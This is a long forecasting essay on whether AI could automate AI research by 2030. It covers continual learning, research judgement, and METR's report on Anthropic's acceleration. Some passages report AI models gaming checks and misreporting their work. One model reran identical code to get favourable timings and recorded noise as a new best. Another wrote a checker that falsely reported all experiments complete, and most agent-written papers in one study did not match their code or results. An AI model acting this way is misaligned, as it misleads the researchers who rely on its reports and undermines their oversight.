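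Nearly all these methods count as LLM-based under the model question, which allows notes, copies and weights that change during use. The self-editing model is a borderline case. It changed its weights without any training, but almost all its abilities still came from ordinary LLM training.

### Whether AI research needs it

AI research may need less continual learning than most jobs because so much of it is written down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in February 2026 that a model can read a codebase into its context and immediately learn what might take a new employee six months. He said that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complained about its lack of experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase works as an external memory. AI research shares much of this advantage, since its code, experiment logs and results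 are all in files.

Whether a whole project would fit in a model's context depends on how fast contexts grow. As an invented example, a project that produces 50,000 tokens of useful text a day would produce 12.5 million in 250 working days. Amodei spoke of contexts of a million tokens. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts their growth at 30-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach 12.5 million tokens in about nine months. Patel pointed out that contexts had reached 128,000 tokens by 2023 and had grown much more slowly since. Amodei's figure, from a little over two years later, is about eight times as large. At that average rate, contexts would take nearly three more years to reach 12.5 million tokens. That would still be before the end of 2030, but the models would also have to use such long contexts well, at a bearable cost.

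Frequent retraining also helps, because developers who replace a model every few months can train the new one on what thousands of copies of the old one learned. The commenter under Patel's post suggested that AI agents could eventually run this process themselves, deciding which skills they lacked and building the training to acquire them. They might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn something, but with tens of thousands of copies they could still learn it sooner. This is especially relevant to AI research, because a system that had automated the research would also be retraining the models.

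But a long project also produces knowledge that nobody writes down. A researcher may sense that a result looks wrong, or remember how a similar idea failed, without being able to say in advance which details will matter. Retraining could capture some of this, but only if it is in the records, and many copies of a model can't share a lesson that none of them noticed. Lambert argued in Interconnects that what Patel calls continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and that the solution is to give models better access to context, but better access won't be enough for knowledge that nobody recorded.

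### Three probabilities to estimate

"Do LLMs need continual learning?" is too vague to forecast, so it helps to estimate three probabilities:

- n is the chance that taking over AI research requires a system to keep learning from experience about as well as a good employee does.
- w is the chance that, if so, long contexts, notes and frequent retraining will be adequate workarounds by the end of 2030.
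- a is the chance that, if the workarounds fail, developers will by then have LLMs that learn well by changing their weights during use.

All three should assume a system that can already finish year-long software tasks, because the 50% estimate in the starting forecast assumes one. Such a system must be able to keep track of a year's work, so w should be higher than current benchmarks alone suggest.

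Forecasts of when continual learning will be solved vary widely. In February, Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. None of the published results above looks like one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. Company insiders know about unpublished work, but they also have reasons to sound optimistic. Researchers still measured forgetting in July, which justifies some caution, though they used small models.

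The chance that a lack of continual learning won't stop LLMs is:

(1 − n) + n × w + n × (1 − w) × a

With invented values of 60% for n, 55% for w and 40% for a, this comes to 40% + 33% + 11%, or 84%. So someone can believe that continual learning is probably necessary and still think this need is unlikely to stop LLMs by 2030. A sceptic who chose 90%, 20% and 25% would get 46%.

The starting forecast of 40% includes a 50% estimate that already allows for missing abilities, so multiplying the forecast by either figure would count them twice. But a forecaster who assumed 84% when making that estimate, and was then persuaded by Byrnes to accept the sceptic's 46%, should lower the estimate to 50% × 46 ÷ 84, or about 27%. With an 80% chance of reaching the one-year horizon, the overall forecast would fall from 40% to 22%.

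## Judging research judgement and work that is hard to check

A system could finish year-long tasks and learn from experience but still spend its time on the wrong experiments. Research judgement is the skill of choosing questions and experiments and interpreting results. It is hard to train because developers have no quick way to tell good judgement from bad.

### Why models learn checkable work fastest

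Reinforcement learning works best where attempts are easy to mark accurately, because the model gets more practice and learns less from flukes. Mathematics has both advantages. Arora, a Princeton researcher quoted by Physics World, expects human markers to give way soon to proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof. But no program can determine whether a research question was worth asking, and people may need years to find out.

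AI research includes work of both kinds, and a lot in between.

| Work | What shows success | Speed and cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Making training or inference faster | Tokens per second, cost per answer | Minutes or hours, usually cheap |
| Debugging | The error disappears | Minutes, though other bugs may remain |
| Choosing architectures and data for pre-training | Better predictions of text the model has not seen | Hours to weeks, and small runs can mislead |
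| Post-training | Benchmark scores and people's ratings | Days, and models can learn to exploit the score |
| Explaining a surprising result | More experiments, expert opinion | Days to months |
| Choosing a research direction | Whether it pays off | Months to years |

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. High-level planning took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's success. AI could therefore do most of the hours of research work while people still did the high-level planning.

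### The comparison with mathematics

Patel argued in December 2025 that human-level AI was not close, but he has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) estimates that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

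Patel points out that models did this without showing that they could ask deep questions or open up new fields. Mathematicians care about those abilities because they want to understand concepts, not just settle conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory. Grinding through random changes to a training recipe could be very valuable, even though doing the same with random conjectures would do little for mathematics. Models are already good at persisting and at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and these skills are useful in AI research.

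Patel's example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. If so, a tireless system trying combinations of known ideas might have found it. But the example looks stronger in hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had to choose between attention and plenty of other promising ideas that led nowhere.

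Patel takes the point about deep questions from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord says that machines took over numerical calculation, then the manipulation of symbols, and are now taking over proof, which leaves people to choose questions and invent fields such as probability theory. (The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao also treats finding and checking a proof as just one stage of solving a problem.) A single line of a journal page has room for more possible statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without first generating the bad ones. Ord thinks there is very little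 evidence on whether AI can do this. Without a good benchmark for this skill, developers also have no good reward for training it.

This matters for AI research too, even though a company already has its question, which is what would make the model better. That question has about as many possible answers as there are statements in Ord's example, and nobody can test them all. Ord compares choosing a mathematical question to finding a hypothesis worth testing in science.

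But Patel could reasonably reply that a proof also has far too many possible sequences of steps to search, and that models learned to find proofs because they got clear feedback on millions of attempts. They might learn to choose experiments the same way, if experiments could provide enough clear feedback.

### When experiments are slow, costly or misleading

Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that in October OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. That success rate of about 9% is excellent in mathematics, where persistence works because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained at the time that OpenAI had described neither its procedure nor its failure rate. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the result might be a step towards general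 intelligence, or just a clever use of synthetic data and the proof checker Lean that would not carry over to anything else.

Suppose that one idea in 100 improves a model (the numbers here are invented). A company will spend an average of $10,000 to find an improvement if each test costs $100, and $100 million if each test costs $1 million. At the higher price, the ability to reject bad ideas without testing them becomes very valuable. Testing ideas on small models first saves money, but Anthropic notes in its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that promising ideas must still be shown to work at scale.

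Experiments are also noisy. A formal proof that passes the checker is correct however many attempts came before it. But if an agent tests 100 changes to a training recipe that have no effect, the best of them will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original by luck. Unless the agent reruns its winners, testing more such changes will only make the best one look better.

Mythos Preview went further and looked for such luck on purpose. While trying to make a piece of code faster, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a favourable measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best, treating noise as progress even though the task was very easy to check.

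Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that somebody has to define a measure before a model can improve on it. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that models can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that pre-training already has such a measure, the model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. He suggests others, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that a method built for one measure often helps with many. For example, people invented the transformer for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

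Patel's answer is convincing for pre-training but weaker for later training, where a benchmark score can rise because the model has learned the benchmark. Some of his measures would also be very slow to use. One is how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Testing each new idea that way could mean training a model from scratch.

### Predicting which ideas will work

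When experiments are expensive, a good researcher has to predict their results before running them. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues measured this skill directly in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They took eight old machine-learning competitions, chose a middling solution to each, and had three LLMs propose and carry out 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five LLMs then saw the code and each proposed change, and predicted the new score.

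Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time and explaining about half the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38, and Kimi K3 came last with 0.13. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2, so models may miss the ideas that matter most. More reasoning helped the best models, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49.

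The study probably overstates the models' ability somewhat, because it is easier to tell deliberately harmful changes from good ones than to tell a company's fifty best ideas apart. It includes no human results, so it doesn't show whether an R² of 0.49 is better or worse than a good researcher would achieve.

Even so, its arithmetic suggests that weaker judgement may not be a serious obstacle. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first delivers on average √R² of the gain from the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. Suppose an excellent human researcher would get 80% (an invented figure) when choosing among ten ideas. Opus 5.5 could match this by choosing among about 16 ideas, but Kimi K3 would need nearly 2,000. Generating ideas takes an LLM very little compute, so it can easily make up for slightly weaker judgement by considering more of them, but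 not for much weaker judgement. The calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the first ten. Extra ideas also don't help if the model would never propose the right one.

### Giving agents a whole research project

Researchers have also tested whether AI can do a research project from start to finish. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major 2025 machine-learning conference. The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance.

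The achievement was modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they didn't edit them. The team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The system used models that developers have long since replaced.

In a harder test, an outside tester gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Anthropic doesn't name the tester, but *METR*, a web page about the evaluator, attributes the work to METR. The model rediscovered four of the insights, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. An experienced research engineer would need an estimated several days to a week to develop and test those four. The testers thought the model judged the quality of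 its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It was also short of time, so four out of five is a lower bound. But the task had a clear score and quick feedback, so it tested the model's ability to find good ideas more than its ability to recognise them without help. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Mythos 5.2.

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried to test agents without a score to guide them, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data would predict. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments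 and web access, but not the original papers. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

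The agents failed at deciding what to do. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on too little data, and dropped it for a weaker one. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Neither fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

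The AI reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human ones. If models are better at recognising bad research than at avoiding it in their own work, developers could use the models' verdicts as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Yamada and colleagues tested an automated reviewer on conference papers from 2025, and it scored 66% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier study. A reward that noisy might still be useful, but it would be much less reliable than a proof checker.

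The trial covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own preferred approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released better models since. Repeating the trial with them would help settle the disagreement over Patel's argument, because the original authors are much more likely to accept the work if he is right about how capable current models are. Kirgis and colleagues also caution that nobody outside the companies knows how much progress depends on open-ended research of this kind and how much comes from raising well-defined scores.

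### Superhuman engineers without new ideas

Lambert expects the pattern in these tests to last. Many parts of training and running a model have simple measures of success, and the possible gains are large. Companies have sometimes cut the cost of serving a model by 10% to 30% after announcing its price. Lambert thinks that within a few years agents will push the efficiency of running models close to the limit set by the chips. After that, further gains come from designing chips and models together, which takes longer.

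Lambert thinks good ideas become more valuable relative to good execution as engineering gets cheaper. Models would be far cheaper to run, but might have no economically valuable superhuman skills outside mathematics and programming. The answer to the model question would then probably be "no" in 2030, because the research would suffer without people to supply the ideas.

But when engineering takes less effort, unusual ideas also become easier to test. Lambert expects automated research to explore new architectures too, so Lambert and Patel disagree about how much such a search can discover. A large search should find some important ideas if they are mostly new combinations of known parts, but it may only refine what already exists if they depend on somebody seeing the problem differently.

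Such ideas are also rare, with three major changes of method in 16 years by the earlier count, so Lambert's view is hard to test. AI that matched the best researchers at everything except inventing the next transformer might run a company's research for years before anyone noticed what was missing. It would probably pass the test suggested in the model question, which is three months without a loss of pace. A forecaster who agrees with Lambert about big ideas should therefore still give a sizeable probability to "yes".

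### From AI research to other fields

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would still fall short of TED-AI, the milestone that covers nearly all mental work. Mowshowitz expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to be quick, because a SAR could itself build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that many people with long timelines doubt this step, because they think AI will run short of data from other fields or struggle with tasks that have no clear measure of success. Tadepalli finds that plausible but hasn't studied it closely, and points out that METR's report on Anthropic covers AI research but not what comes afterwards.

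Patel grants that today's models are narrow. He says GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. It is still much better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did.

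Patel takes this as evidence against the sceptics. The data got better mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it with AI, which required no expertise in other fields. These methods work for subjects people have written a lot about, but they can't supply the results of a drug trial that nobody has run, or the unwritten habits of a particular laboratory. AI could collect that data only as fast as trials and laboratory work produce it, unless it learned much more from much less data. Learning from less data is itself an AI research problem with fairly good measures of success, so a SAR might solve it, which is the best reason to think the step could be short.

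AI might not need TED-AI's full range of abilities to be extremely powerful. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, says people might have very little chance of competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

For now, skill at AI research carries over to other sciences only in part. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. All the work could be done in code. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, with no time limit, and none of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions. In 114, the agent broke rules on honesty, most often because the paper did not match the agent's code or recorded results. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program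 to check that its experiments were complete. The program reported that 41 out of 41 were, but the agent had copied the list of experiments from its own faulty schedule and left out four it had planned.

The standard was severe, since one missing file could fail a paper, and no human scientists attempted the same tasks. Partial scores are improving rapidly. Opus 4.8 met 60% of the conditions specific to each project, Opus 5.5 met 80%, and GPT-6 Astra met the most, 84%. GPT-6 Astra also passed every honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers. It was the judge as well, though it still failed all 15 of its own papers overall. These models are getting better at other sciences before they can take over AI research, which suggests that the two kinds of skill grow together. But every project was computational, so the results are weak evidence about fields that rely on data from patients, factories or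 courts.

This step is best forecast separately. For example, someone who gives a 40% chance of a SAR by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance that TED-AI would follow within a year, should give a 20% chance of both. News that AI research has sped up might raise the 40% to 60%, which would raise the combined figure to 30%. Only evidence about other fields should change the 50%.

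## Reading the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's November report on Anthropic. Even people who accept METR's main finding disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused and whether the speed-up makes a plateau less likely.

### What METR saw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used to train them, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. Brinsa notes that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

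Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most of its employees. Anyone tracking only product launches would misjudge the pace of progress, because a model can help with research long before the public sees it, and some models never go on sale.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The evidence it withheld included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, with Anthropic saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

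METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might cost it access to companies in future. It did contradict Anthropic on one important point. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote its conclusion that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". (A company about to sell shares may not have minded hearing that.)

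### How METR measured the pace

Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index to combine the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. A steady rise on this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so if the score rises twice as fast, time horizons double in half the time.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | What it allows for |
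|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks varies |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Progress at other companies |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising | Everything METR saw, including the redacted evidence |

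Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making about two years of ordinary progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only noise in the scores. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the other analyses fitted the data about equally well, and some of them show hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its trend is the better guide to real progress. Most of the METR team settled on a doubling.

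The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR was much less sure that messier work had sped up as much. The best models also already solve most of the problems in Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

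AI was still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". In a more typical account, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to write, but now tried far more ideas.

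### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works out in three steps how much AI must have sped up the researchers to double the pace of progress.

The first step is to work out how much faster the algorithms must be improving. Since training compute grew no faster than before, better algorithms must have supplied all the extra progress:

algorithmic pace = 1 + (overall pace − 1) ÷ s

Here s is the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms. If s is a half, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, as in Anthropic's example. If s is two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

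The second step brings in experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Cotra assumes that it matters as much as labour:

algorithmic pace = √(labour × experiment compute)

Both are measured relative to their usual trend. If experiment compute stays on trend, doubling the algorithmic pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra therefore gets an uplift of 4 to 9.

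The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may have reached about 10 after several months of this, though it could be substantially more or less.

A tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, including the thinking, reading and talking. That is usually more than a ten-person team would produce, since ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

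The second step squares an uncertain number, so small changes in METR's estimate make a large difference to the result. The table applies the first two steps to other estimates, assuming algorithms account for half of ordinary progress.

| Overall pace due to AI | Reason for using it | Algorithmic pace | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low figure that would not have surprised METR | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
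| 1.4 times | Index with all developers included | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 times | AI causes 80% of a doubling | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | AI causes all of a doubling | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | High figure that would not have surprised METR | 5 times | 25 times |

Someone who accepts both METR's report and Cotra's formula could still believe in an uplift of 3 or of 25, so narrowing the range requires other evidence.

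### Why staff reports don't settle it

Anthropic's employees said in October that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. Cotra notes that this is close to the derived figure of 10. But the employees' figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

AI can make people 12 times faster at most of their job without making them nearly that much faster overall. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a researcher's work 12-fold and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Ten hours of work would then take 40 minutes for the part AI speeds up and two hours for the rest, so the researcher would be 3.75 times faster overall. But a researcher thinking only of the part AI speeds up would report a 12-fold gain.

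Tadepalli, who has written several analyses of METR's report, reviewed it in eight hours with AI. The review would probably have taken a full working week without AI, which would make the speed-up fivefold. But this was a single short stretch of work that suited AI unusually well. Tadepalli also suspects that people overstate their gains when asked to give them as multiples, since few who say "12 times" would claim to be 1,100% more productive.

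METR has experimental evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in the first half of 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%, although the developers thought the tools had made them faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date. People may still misjudge their speed-up, however, because better models don't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

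When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and more developers, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The true uplift is therefore probably smaller than surveys indicate, but it may be larger than trials now measure.

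Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to support its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found in May that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What the companies measure

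Companies also publish figures that don't depend on how fast people feel they are working, though none measures uplift directly. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

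The typical engineer was also contributing eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Similarly, METR found in March that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a public benchmark's automatic tests.

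An eightfold rise in code is still informative. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers an uplift of more than twofold. That is a substantial uplift, but well below tenfold.

Anthropic has also begun to estimate how much of its research AI leads, one of three measures it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Using ratings from its own models, it put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. This share reflects the ability needed to automate research more closely than any count of code does. But AI may be leading the easiest work first, and the figure depends on how the models classify work as AI-led.

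OpenAI's measures show heavy use of AI but less sign of a dramatic uplift. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads one of OpenAI's charts as showing that token spending by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks, reaching $7,500 a day by mid-August. A company would be unlikely to allow this if the agents were useless, although OpenAI probably pays much less than the list price for its own models. OpenAI also surveyed its researchers about what AI is worth to them, and one of the main objections to Cotra's estimate is based on their answers.

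Before METR's report, outside estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering but only about 1.15-fold faster progress overall. Cotra's first two steps give nearly the same result for a 1.6-fold labour uplift, so the disagreement is more about how much faster researchers now work than about the formula. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked four times as many hours. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz found it odd that so many people were surprised by METR's answer. In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

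### How much extra experiments explain

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November had become much less comfortable with them, partly because METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Cotra's derivation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend, and Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly did not.

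Tadepalli argues that it would be strange for Anthropic to see its researchers become drastically more productive and not give them more computing power to match. If AI lets researchers write ten experiments in the time they used to need for one, the experiments will have to wait for chips. Each chip moved to research is then worth more than before, so a sensible company would move a lot of them.

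This greatly changes the answer in Cotra's formula, where tripling the algorithmic pace requires the product of labour and experiment compute to reach nine times its trend. If experiment compute reached twice its trend, labour would need to reach only 4.5 times its own. If both rose by the same factor, each would need to reach only three times its trend. A threefold uplift in labour is far easier to believe than a ninefold or tenfold one, and it would still produce everything METR observed.

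Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, then used a model by Greenblatt to estimate how much of the acceleration came from labour and how much from compute. In the model, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the progress and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute.

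The weakest part is the assumption that Anthropic can keep getting more computing power at the same cost. It must buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, so it may have added much less computing power than would be optimal under the model. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli answers that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to get back to 80%. That seems steep, but chips were scarce in 2026, and only Anthropic's records could show what it did.

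One researcher METR interviewed supports Tadepalli's view of the bottleneck, saying that ideas and compute now limited the team and code no longer did. METR nevertheless foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks both can be true, because Anthropic can respond to a bottleneck by allocating more chips.

METR could in one sense be right about the 80% even if Tadepalli is right about compute. If Anthropic bought the extra experiments only because AI had made them worth running, AI caused both the labour uplift and the extra compute. A forecaster still needs to separate the two, because a speed-up that depends on extra chips can continue only while the company can find more of them, and because it requires less capable AI than the same speed-up without extra chips.

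### What researchers would give up for AI

Tadepalli's other objection is that a large uplift implies trade-offs that researchers would probably reject. In Greenblatt's model, if AI makes everyone seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute or fire 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. At the 12-fold uplift in the Slack polls, the same formula gives a compute loss of about 95%.

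When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the model, losing 30% of compute slows algorithmic progress to 85% of its former pace (0.7^0.45). To make up for that, AI must make labour about 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that a labour speedup of this size would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%.

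This is a better question than "how many times faster are you?", because it makes people compare AI with something whose value they know. But the 1.3 is the uplift over GPT-5.2 rather than over working without AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. If GPT-5.2 provided an uplift of 1.5 (an invented figure), the total would be about 2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, soon after METR's baseline period ended, so the 1.3 is a fair measure of what newer models have added since the acceleration began. Tadepalli's objection is strongest on that comparison.

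The answers also came from a company other than Anthropic, while METR's estimate is only about Anthropic, which may have better internal models or make better use of them. People may also be bad at valuing a hypothetical loss of compute. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

Tadepalli has another reason for doubt, which is Google DeepMind's recent progress. Its newest Gemini models have nearly caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many people thought DeepMind had weaker internal models and was less able to automate its research. If AI uplift now determined which company progressed fastest, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that the gap between internal models may be as wide as ever. A company can also catch up for other reasons, such as having more chips or using ideas that have spread from its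 rivals.

### A lasting change or a temporary jump

METR's case also depends on whether the rise is a steeper trend or a single jump, which could come from one unusually large model. The unreleased models in METR's data make a single jump hard to argue for, because their scores continued along the steeper line. Mowshowitz notes that from the released models alone, people could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

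But a jump followed by a smaller acceleration could also explain the data. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks after the jump for researchers to put the new model to use raises this to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times its old level for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times. Under Cotra's first two steps, a pace of 1.63 would require a labour uplift of about 5.

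AI would probably contribute little to a jump of this kind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the gains in Mythos Preview to human research. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. METR's confidence about training compute is evidence against size as the explanation, but dprkay finds it hard to see why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 unless it also used more compute. Mythos may have been on trend and Opus 4.7 well below it.

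Hiring may also have helped. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest. A third favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

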